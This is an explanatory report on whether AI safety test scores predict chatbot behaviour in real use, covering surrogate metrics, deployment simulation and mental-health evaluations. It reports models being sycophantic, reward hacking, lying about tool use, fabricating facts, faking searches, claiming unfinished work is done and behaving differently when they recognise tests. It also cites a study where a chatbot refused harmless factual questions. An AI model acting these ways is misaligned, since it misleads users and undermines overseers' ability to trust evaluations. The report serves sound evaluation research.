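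expected gain in outcome = 0.05 + 0.093 × (gain in score − 0.5)

The actual gain varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22 points, which gives these decisions:

| Gain in test score | Expected gain in outcome | Chance of no improvement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% | A/B test |
| +1 | +0.10 | 33% | A/B test |
| +2 | +0.19 | 19% | A/B test |
| +2.94 | +0.28 | 10% | Ship |
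| +4 | +0.38 | 4% | Ship |

The team can ship a change that raises the score by at least 2.94 points, which is the surrogate threshold effect for this test. It should reject any change that lowers the score by more than 3.02 points. About 14% of changes qualify for shipping and 6% for rejection, so the other 80% still need an A/B test, even though an R-squared of 0.6 is respectable. If the R-squared were 0.3, the threshold for shipping would rise to 4.84 points.

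### Noise in the record of past changes

To use the rule, a team has to estimate the R-squared from past launches, and both effects in each pair contain measurement error. The error makes the relationship look weaker than it is. For the support agent, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The true effects on the test score have a variance of 4, and measurement error adds 1. The share of the observed variance that is real is 4/5, or 0.8.
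2. The true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09, and an A/B test with a standard error of 0.3 points adds another 0.09. Here the real share is 0.5.
3. The observed R-squared is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.24.

A team that saw 0.24 might abandon quite an informative test. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known measurement error from the observed variances. With 200 past changes, the correction works on average, but a single estimate can be far from the true value. When the noise was as large as the real variation and the true value was 0.5, the typical error was 0.17.

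Other faults in the record make the relationship look stronger than it is. If the team scores the same conversations for both the test and the outcome, the errors in the two measures are correlated, and a true R-squared of 0.6 can appear as 0.86 or higher. Mixing different kinds of change can be just as misleading. In the paper's example, the score doesn't predict outcomes within either of two groups of changes, but one group has higher scores and better outcomes throughout. Pooling the groups gives an R-squared of 0.81.

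This matters for claims about new models because a company's record may consist mostly of smaller changes. In one simulation, Schultzberg assumes an R-squared of 0.72 for prompt tweaks and 0.02 for model swaps. A team that fits one rule to both kinds of change and applies it to model swaps ships about 10% of the swaps. Of those, 10.6% fail to help users, more than twice the team's 5% limit. If the team had fitted the rule to model swaps alone, it would have sent every swap to an A/B test. Nobody has published the real R-squared values for safety tests.

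### A grader that is less accurate on one model

A grader that makes the same mistakes on both models only shrinks the measured difference between them, but a grader that is less accurate on one model can reverse that difference.

In Schultzberg's example, the old model gives good answers 63% of the time and the new one 65%. The grader recognises 90% of the old model's good answers, but only 87% of the new model's, perhaps because it isn't used to their style. It wrongly passes 5% of bad answers from either model. The measured pass rates are then:

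- old model: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%
- new model: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

The error has turned a real improvement of 2 points into a measured decline of 0.25. A larger test would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer. The error can just as easily favour the new model, since language models tend to prefer text they wrote themselves. A developer that grades its new model with a closely related model should therefore check the grader against human labels separately for the old and new models' answers, because a single agreement figure for the whole test would hide this bias.

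### Why tests need random audits

Once a team starts shipping changes because they score well on the short-term test, it stops learning whether the test predicts the later outcome. The team sends high-scoring changes straight to users without measuring that outcome, and runs A/B tests only on changes with middling scores.

The relationship between the short-term measure and the later outcome can break down among the changes that clear the threshold. Teams that know the threshold will look for changes that clear it, and some of those changes will improve the score without helping anyone. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Schultzberg simulated such a breakdown in a team that considers 150 changes per period and accepts a 10% risk. After the breakdown, about six of the changes the team shipped each period, or 31%, did not help users. The remaining A/B tests looked almost normal, and monitoring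 them detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

The remedy is to A/B test a random sample of the high-scoring changes anyway. When the simulated team did this with 40% of the changes it would otherwise have shipped untested, it detected the breakdown in 96% of runs, typically within three or four periods. The sample has to be random because a team that tests only the changes it doubts learns little about the others.

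In these terms, American doctors spent years prescribing encainide and flecainide with no audit, and then CAST provided one.

### The test on real headlines

Schultzberg also tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that ran thousands of randomised experiments on its headlines. In each one, different visitors saw different headlines for the same article, and Upworthy counted the clicks. After exclusions, 183 pairs of headlines remained. A language model, GPT-4o mini, rated each headline five times for how clearly it told readers what they would get.

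Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise should have reduced the observed R-squared to no less than about 68% of its true value. But even after correction, the R-squared was only 0.023, so the ratings barely predicted which headline would get more clicks. For a 10% risk, the rule required a gain of 134 points, but the scale ends at 100, so all 183 changes went to an A/B test. That is the right response to an uninformative score.

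The paper points out that a clear headline is not the same as a tempting one, so the result is less damning than it looks. A grader designed to predict clicks might have done better. The exercise still shows that a team can measure a score very precisely and have no grounds to act on it.

All the outcomes in the paper are commercial, such as clicks, revenue or resolved requests. The paper does not apply its method to harm, where the numbers would be much less favourable. Suppose a chatbot contributes to a serious injury for 10 in every million users a month, and a typical new model raises or lowers this by 2 per million. An A/B test with a million users in each group would measure the change with a standard error of about 4.5 per million. Only a sixth of the observed variance would then come from real differences between models. With the same test as before, a true R-squared of 0.6 would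 appear as 0.08.

The team could try to correct for the noise, but it would need many past releases, and a company that releases a major model every few months doesn't have 200 of them. The team would also have to find out which users had been injured. And a 10% chance of making things worse may be tolerable for a support agent, but not when the outcome is someone's death. So for now, a developer can follow the logic of the method but can't calculate how much a safety score must improve to justify a claim of less harm.

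### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has released an update that looked good on short-term measures but made the model worse. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which made the model markedly more sycophantic. According to an account OpenAI published a week later, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

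Before release, OpenAI's offline tests of the model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test that specifically measured sycophancy. It released the model based on the favourable results despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

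OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had combined badly. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believed sometimes favour more agreeable answers. It also believed that the changes together had weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

An A/B test is normally the safeguard against a misleading offline test, but here it failed too. OpenAI's A/B test measured whether users liked the model, which is itself a proxy for whether the model was good for them. Schultzberg's rule protects only the outcome that a team chooses to measure. If OpenAI had followed the rule with user approval as the outcome, it would probably still have shipped the update, and a random audit of approval would have confirmed the decision.

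Training the model on thumbs-up ratings made them a worse proxy for helpfulness. A thumbs-up usually goes with a helpful answer, but a model trained to earn more of them can do so by being more helpful or more agreeable, and the number of thumbs-up is not enough to tell which happened.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. The GPT-5 system card, published four months later, includes scores from a sycophancy test. This test covers a failure that OpenAI now knows to look for. To find others before release, the company has since used deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model generates new responses to recent real conversations. Like the sycophancy test, this measures the model's responses rather than what later happens to users.

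## Whether release tests predict behaviour in use

A developer can check whether a better safety score means less misbehaviour in use by running its tests, releasing the model and then grading a sample of the model's real answers. Nobody can yet say how much harm a better score prevents. OpenAI did this check for a series of releases in 2025 and 2026. Its usual release tests were poor predictors of which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common. A newer method, in which the unreleased model responds to real conversations, did better but missed some large increases in misbehaviour.

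### Weighting failures by how often people ask

The simplest way to get from a test score to behaviour in use is the correction that Yu and colleagues propose, which multiplies the failure rate on each subject by the share of real queries about it. They took refusal rates from AIR 2024, a safety benchmark, and the shares from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. The correction can reverse a comparison, as two of the models in their data show:

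| Subject | Share of real queries | Claude 3 Opus refuses | Llama 3 8B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 90.0% |
| Hate speech | 0.14% | 91.0% | 82.2% |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 82.8% | 79.3% |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 68.8% | 80.2% |
| Estimated failures per 1,000 queries | | 20.0 | 13.7 |

Claude 3 Opus refused more often on three of the four subjects and had the higher average refusal rate, 85% against 83%. But people asked for sexual content far more often than for anything else in the table, and Opus refused those requests less often, so its estimated number of failures is almost 50% higher. Whether that made Opus less safe depends on how much harm each failure does, which the estimate leaves out because it counts an explicit story and advice on self-harm as one failure each.

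The correction also assumes that a model fails on real queries as often as on test prompts about the same subject, although test prompts are often harder. It can't change which model looks better within a single subject, because it multiplies both models' failure rates by the same number. If a new model does better on test prompts about self-harm, it will still look better on that subject after the correction, even if it does worse in use.

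The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and performance in the real world. It gives three reasons: many benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to measure, good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and testers cannot anticipate every way a model might fail. In one study it cites, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. According to the report, testing before release has also become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use.

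### How deployment simulation works

With deployment simulation, OpenAI avoids having to write test prompts at all. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
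3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Label the answers with a fixed grader. The share that shows a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, run the same grader on the model's real answers and compare.

If the grader finds 40 hateful answers among 200,000, for example, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. Because the sample is random, each kind of request appears about as often as it does in use. The comparison also doesn't unfairly favour the new model, as it would if testers had picked prompts that the old model failed on.

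The simulation covers only one answer per conversation, so it doesn't show how the user would have replied to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

The researchers evaluated the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools, with GPT-5 as the grader. The results describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic, because the researchers left out corporate accounts, conversations with attached files, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and temporary chats, which people may well choose for their most sensitive questions.

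### Whether the tests got the direction right

To support a claim that a new model is safer, tests must at least show the right direction of change. OpenAI's system cards report results on "challenging prompts", real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. These tests cover nine of the 20 categories, so the three releases after GPT-5 give 27 changes to predict. In 13 of them, the rate of misbehaviour in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The challenging prompts showed the right direction in 7 of the 13 (54%), about what chance would give, while deployment simulation did so in 12 (92%).

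This is the kind of evidence needed for trial-level surrogacy, except that the outcome is misbehaviour rather than harm. But the difference in accuracy between the tests and the simulation is less certain than the percentages suggest. Three of the tests' six misses concern extremism, where no model ever failed the test, so the scores could not show a change. In the other ten cases, the tests were right seven times and the simulation nine. Extremist answers are also so rare that GPT-5.1's rate of 2.0 per 100,000 represents about four answers in roughly 200,000 sampled conversations. Across all 27 changes, including small ones, the tests were right 16 times and the simulation 20.

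The release of GPT-5.2 shows how far test results and use can diverge. GPT-5.2 failed fewer challenging prompts than GPT-5.1 in every category where either model failed any:

| Category | Failures on challenging prompts, GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | Undesired answers per 100,000 in ChatGPT, GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 29.4% → 19.0% | 70.4 → 56.0 |
| Sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% | 53.0 → 88.7 |
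| Hate | 15.9% → 2.1% | 38.0 → 17.8 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 16.3% → 7.7% | 23.6 → 13.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% → 2.1% | 19.7 → 24.9 |
| Graphic violence | 14.5% → 9.1% | 11.3 → 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% → 0.9% | 9.4 → 7.2 |
| Self-harm | 7.2% → 4.7% | 5.5 → 5.0 |
| Extremism | 0% → 0% | 2.0 → 0.8 |

The test results suggested an improvement in almost every category. In ChatGPT, undesired answers became rarer in six categories but not in the other three, and undesired sexual content rose by two thirds. The total for all nine categories fell 3%, from 233 to 225 per 100,000, though some answers may count in more than one category. Neither the tests nor deployment simulation predicted the rise in sexual content.

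Release tests can also make a new model look worse than it is. GPT-5.1 failed more than twice as many challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing as GPT-5 did, but failing answers on that topic became 44% less common in ChatGPT.

### Forecasting how often a model will misbehave

Deployment simulation forecasts how often a new model will misbehave, as well as whether that rate will rise or fall. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. A high correlation is easy to get because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. A harder test is whether the simulation is more accurate than assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one.

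For GPT-5.4, it did not. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the statistical test gave no sign of an advantage (p = 0.66). It helped mostly where something had changed. By the size of the error, it beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Some of its largest successes and failures were:

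| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |

The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.2 suggested that calculator hacking, emotional reliance and fabricated facts would become less common, but all three became more common. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for information, was 21 times as common as forecast. The error on emotional reliance is more worrying, because the rate rose to two and a half times its earlier level and the simulation did not predict any rise. The simulation correctly forecast that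 lying about tools would triple.

Williams and colleagues looked for the source of the errors by having GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the actual rates. The differences between the simulated and actual rates accounted for most of the largest errors, which suggests that the simulation did not match ChatGPT closely enough. Without that mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the mismatch came mainly from a difference in the software used to generate answers, which OpenAI has since addressed.

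OpenAI's researchers registered their hypotheses and a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they improved the simulation and froze new forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore blind, but the researchers did not make them all before release. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors that had made their method look better than it was. Before the corrections, the simulation had slightly outperformed the no-change forecast, but the difference was not statistically significant.

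The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated audit later detected it in a simulation of that release. This is limited evidence, because it concerns one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about. The audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new. An audit of that size should detect any new behaviour that occurs more than about 3 times per 100,000 answers, provided it detects everything that appears at least ten times. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in the sample.

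### Rates that change while the model stays the same

The nine categories of disallowed content add up to 195 undesired answers per 100,000 for GPT-5, 233 for GPT-5.1, 225 for GPT-5.2 and 274 for GPT-5.4. A rate in production traffic depends on what people ask as well as on how the model answers, so the highest total does not by itself show that GPT-5.4 was the least safe of the four.

Williams and colleagues compared the rates of the earlier models week by week. At the median, a category's rate varied more during a single release than between one release and the next. Changes between releases exceeded those within a release only among the largest variations. Part of the variation may come from OpenAI's updates to the system prompt and other settings while a model was in use.

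If a rate drifts between 10 and 20 per 100,000 from week to week, a developer that compares a bad week for the old model with a good week for the new one could report a 50% reduction even if the models behave identically. OpenAI's figure of 65 to 80% fewer undesired answers in October 2025 could have this problem if it came from a simple before-and-after comparison, though drift is less likely to explain falls that large on three subjects at once.

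It is fairer to compare the models on the same conversations. When both answered conversations from GPT-5.2's period in the simulation, GPT-5.4's total for the nine categories was 6% lower than GPT-5.2's. In real use, it was 22% higher. Either people's requests had changed or the simulation missed something about how GPT-5.4 behaves in ChatGPT, but we can't tell which from the totals.

### Whether models can tell a test from real use

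Real conversations have another advantage over written tests, which is that a model has less reason to think someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real ChatGPT conversations | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 98.9% or more |
| The model's reasoning mentions that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
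| The model reasons about how others oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 62–76% |

In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations. The copy that classified conversations relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

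A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. But the researchers' monitors judged that thoughts about being tested influenced the model's behaviour more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments. That makes good results on alignment tests harder to trust.

This problem now affects outside testers. The publication Transformer quotes Apollo Research as saying that low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment, given its higher rates of evaluation awareness. However, deployment simulation can't fully replace such tests, because ordinary conversations contain few of the high-stakes situations that testers create on purpose.

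### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't run the same simulation because they don't have OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues tried it with 100,000 WildChat conversations. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent ChatGPT traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in use 64% of the time, which is better than chance but still often wrong.

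Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll (2026) hid it from the grader in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, the average error in predicting misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Errors rose more for some kinds of misbehaviour, and roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a doubtful answer as certain.

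When Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat, the errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, such as claiming to have finished a task, as in the other categories. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. These conversations do not contain the situations that an agent encounters when it edits files for hours.

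Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each answer was misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated alignment audits, the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This is surprising, because Petri creates artificial high-stakes situations and WildChat consists mostly of short, everyday chats. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether ordinary behaviour is a good guide to behaviour when the stakes are high, or whether Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as making things up. If the second explanation is right, neither ranking is strong evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour.

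They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The ranking hardly changed when they used o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may predict the behaviour of other companies' models less well.

### Slingshot AI's tests and its users' conversations

Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, compared tests with real use in a different way. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, ran four published test sets on Ash and on three general-purpose models from OpenAI, repeating each prompt 100 times:

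| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers to suicide-related questions that clinicians rated high-risk | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Harmful answers about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs | 20.3% | 52.0% | 42.7% | 6.2% |
| The same, after the user says the answer is for a presentation | 30.7% | 68.7% | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Unsafe answers to plainly harmful requests about self-harm and eating disorders | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.05% |
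| Unsafe answers during a jailbreak attempt about suicide | 0% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

The GPT models do not improve steadily. GPT-5.1 did much worse than GPT-5 on the first two test sets, which supply the first three rows, and GPT-5.2 made up only part of the difference. The other two test sets are saturated. Based on these results, a developer could have called GPT-5.2 much safer than GPT-5.1, even though GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.

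Answering fewer questions directly isn't always safer. The first test set also includes factual questions that clinicians considered very low-risk, such as how many people in the United States die by suicide each year. The GPT models answered all of these directly, while Ash did so only 5% of the time.

OpenAI's traffic data cover the same three GPT models, so it is possible to compare the results on self-harm:

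| Measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to Slingshot's ten prompts on suicide and self-harm | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Failures on OpenAI's challenging prompts | 5.1% | 7.2% | 4.7% |
| Undesired answers per 100,000 in ChatGPT | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

GPT-5.1 did worst of the three models in both tests, but the rate in ChatGPT hardly changed. The rates in use come from roughly 200,000 conversations per model but rest on only about ten answers each, so a moderate change could have gone undetected. A near-quadrupling like the one on Slingshot's prompts probably would not have. Repeating the same ten prompts does not broaden the range of situations tested. Stamatis and colleagues also queried the models directly, outside ChatGPT, and used a different grader.

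They then checked how Ash itself behaved in use:

1. A language model read 20,000 randomly chosen conversations from September and December 2025, four times each, and flagged 800 for a possible risk of suicide or self-injury.
2. Ash's safety classifier, a separate system that displays a banner with crisis resources, had already detected 456 of these.
3. Clinical psychologists reviewed those the classifier had missed and found a real risk in 80.
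4. In 77 of the 80, Ash had given crisis resources in its own reply. In the other three, which all concerned self-injury and not suicide, the user received none.

Those three cases are 0.015% of all the conversations, 0.38% of the flagged ones, and 3.8% of the 80 in which the user's safety depended on the chatbot's own reply. The true number of misses may be higher, because the psychologists reviewed only conversations that the language model had flagged, and in December only those it had flagged in at least three of its four readings.

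Real conversations contained risks that a test writer would be unlikely to think of. One user had developed a private code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm. When the user later expressed these thoughts only in the code, the classifier missed them, but Ash recognised them and gave crisis resources.

Stamatis and colleagues conclude that Ash failed far more often on the tests for suicide and self-injury, at 0.4 to 11.3%, than in real use, but the two failure rates measure different things. They ran the tests on Ash's language model alone, while their audit of real conversations covered the whole product, including the classifier and the banner. Every test prompt came from a set about suicide or self-harm, while most real conversations were about neither. A test answer failed if it gave a direct reply or harmful information, but a real conversation failed only if a person at risk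 received no crisis resources, so an answer with both dangerous advice and a hotline number would fail the test and pass the audit.

Even misbehaviour rates from production traffic can miss answers that are bad only for a particular person, because the grader may have too little information about that person. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), a language model rated health and financial advice from three chatbots on a seven-point scale. The same advice scored about 5 ("safe") when the model had no information about the user, and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it was told that the user was highly vulnerable, for example poor, isolated and chronically ill.

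### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card includes a deployment simulation in which Astra drew about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation used the company's internal coding tasks, so the 92% accuracy that Williams and colleagues measured in ChatGPT does not apply to it.

Coding agents are much harder to simulate than chatbots. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on the state of files and online services at the time. If the developer instead tested an unreleased model on live systems, the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict.

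Williams and colleagues had another language model supply the results that the tools would have returned. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only access to online services. They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated runs and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked the additional material, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. A realistic simulation should produce better forecasts, but confirming that requires comparing the forecasts with what a new model later does.

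OpenAI published the Astra card on the day it released the model, so the serious-flag rate of 0.063% was a forecast. To learn whether the forecast was accurate, OpenAI has to carry out the fifth step, which is to grade Astra's real tasks in the same way. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable across settings.

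Astra's card also still relies on the older kind of test when it calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", a claim based on Astra's answers to challenging requests from production and human red-teaming. Similar tests correctly predicted the direction of change in only 7 of 13 cases for the GPT-5 series. OpenAI may have improved the tests since, and hard prompts remain useful for finding severe failures that are too rare to appear in a random sample. But these tests are weak evidence that Astra misbehaves less often in everyday use.

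OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so there is no production traffic against which to check the internal tests that led to that decision. Any record of forecasts and outcomes will therefore contain only models that OpenAI considered safe enough to release, and it can't show how often the tests lead OpenAI to hold back a model that would have behaved well.

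## Independent tests of the claim that GPT-5 handles mental distress better

OpenAI's figure of 65 to 80% fewer undesired answers about mental distress compares two versions of GPT-5. Most outside researchers have compared something else, usually GPT-5 or a later model with GPT-4o, the model that GPT-5 replaced. Someone who says that GPT-5 handles distress better could mean any of these:

- GPT-5, as OpenAI released it in August 2025, does better than GPT-4o.
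- GPT-5 has done better since the update of October 3, 2025 than it did in August.
- OpenAI's later models, such as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, do better than GPT-4o.

Outside tests give conflicting results on the first claim, little evidence on the second and fairly strong support for the third.

### The Center for Countering Digital Hate's test

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that investigates harmful content online, produced the result least favourable to OpenAI. It sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o 120 prompts each about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers (53%) and GPT-4o gave 52 (43%). GPT-5 also encouraged users to continue the conversation in 99% of its answers, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

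CCDH published these results on October 14, 2025, eleven days after OpenAI's update. Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* quotes OpenAI's objection that the study did not reflect the update, so CCDH evidently tested the earlier version. The results therefore may not show how ChatGPT behaved in mid-October, but this doesn't affect the comparison between GPT-4o and the GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August.

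The gap of 11 answers could be due to chance. If the two sets of answers are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points in GPT-5's favour to 22 points against it. But CCDH appears to have given both models the same prompts, in which case the right test uses only the prompts on which one model failed and the other did not. The gap would be statistically significant only if there were 25 or fewer such prompts, and that number can't be worked out from the two totals alone.

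An earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) gives another reason for caution. *Fake friend*, published two months before the later test, found that 638 of 1,200 ChatGPT answers (53%) were harmful. CCDH confirms in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* that the model was GPT-4o. In the later test, 43% of GPT-4o's answers were harmful, a change about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. At least 297 of the 1,200 answers in the earlier test (25%) contained a follow-up suggestion, while 9% of GPT-4o's answers in the later test encouraged further conversation. Different prompts or grading, or a change to GPT-4o, could explain these differences.

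### Psychotic prompts in JAMA Psychiatry

*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen and colleagues, 2026, *JAMA Psychiatry*) tested ChatGPT as its users see it, with clinicians grading the responses. Shen and colleagues wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might type and paired each with a control statement of similar length and structure but without psychotic content. On August 28 and 29, 2025, they gave all 158 prompts to three versions of ChatGPT: GPT-5 Auto, then the default for paying users; GPT-4o, the previous paid default; and the free version available without an account.

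Clinicians rated the 474 answers blind, on a scale from 0 (completely appropriate) to 2 (completely inappropriate). Two of them rated every answer. When the two ratings differed by one point, the study used the more lenient one, according to the dataset that Shen and colleagues released.

The main result is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a worse rating on psychotic prompts with the odds on control prompts. News reports give different figures for it because the researchers analysed the data in two ways:

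| Version | Each version analysed separately (95% interval) | All versions analysed together (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Auto | 9.08 (4.24–21.02) | 8.53 (3.05–23.84) |
| GPT-4o | 14.15 (6.12–37.23) | – |
| Free version | 43.37 (18.44–112.80) | 25.84 (12.45–53.66) |

The preprint emphasised the 26-fold figure for the free version. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026), which covers the published paper, gives the 43-fold figure for the same answers.

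GPT-5 did significantly better than the free version (p = 0.005), but the free version is a product tier and not necessarily an older model, so this comparison doesn't properly test the claim about GPT-5. GPT-5's odds ratio is about 36% lower than GPT-4o's. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 81% lower to more than twice as high if the two estimates are treated as independent. That assumption is only roughly right because the prompts were the same. The study is therefore compatible with a large improvement, no improvement or a decline.

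An odds ratio can also mislead when used to rank models, because it depends on how well each model handles the control prompts. If two versions both get a worse rating on 40% of psychotic prompts, but one does so on 2% of control prompts and the other on 6%, their odds ratios are 33 and 10. The second looks much safer, although it does no better on psychotic prompts and does worse on control prompts.

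The study gives better evidence on whether any version was good enough. Shen and colleagues concluded that none reliably gave appropriate answers to psychotic content. OpenAI's later tests fit that conclusion, since the August version of GPT-5 passed only 27% of the time on psychosis and mania. Neither result covers the October version, and the researchers noted that at least two new versions of ChatGPT had come out since their test.

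*Between Help and Harm* found a clearer gain in OpenAI's small models. It tested five models on prompts resembling mental health crises, and GPT-5 nano responded significantly more safely than GPT-4o mini. Few ChatGPT users would have chosen either for a conversation about a crisis, so the result is only indirect evidence about the main models.

### ChatGPT and the developer interface

OpenAI also objected that CCDH had accessed GPT-5 through the API, the interface for software developers, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a study by Princeton University researchers, tested how much the interface matters by running the same 14 scenarios on GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through the API. The scenarios involved conspiracy theories, psychosis or mania, and pseudoscience.

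Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns in each of the 56 conversations. For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied the messages across by hand. Two assistants graded every reply for four kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four kinds of good behaviour, including pushing back and referring the user to help. They also rated how strong each behaviour was.

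In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour per reply as GPT-5. GPT-5 showed only slightly more good behaviour and was still sycophantic nearly once per reply. Both models referred users to help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less. GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on, when a user who keeps escalating probably most needs a referral.

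The interface made a large difference for GPT-4o, which showed almost twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT and referred users to help only a fortieth as often. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in ChatGPT than through the API. If CCDH's prompts followed the same pattern, repeating its test in ChatGPT would not have helped OpenAI's case, because GPT-4o's score would have improved and GPT-5 would have looked even worse by comparison. The pattern may not hold for CCDH's prompts, which ask about subjects such as self-harm and drugs, while the Princeton scenarios concern delusions and conspiracies.

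The Princeton study also comes closest to an outside test of the October update. Its 14 scenarios came from Spiral-Bench, a benchmark whose developer had run them through the API in mid-August. Kirgis and colleagues ran them again in early October. GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, and the ratio was roughly reversed in October.

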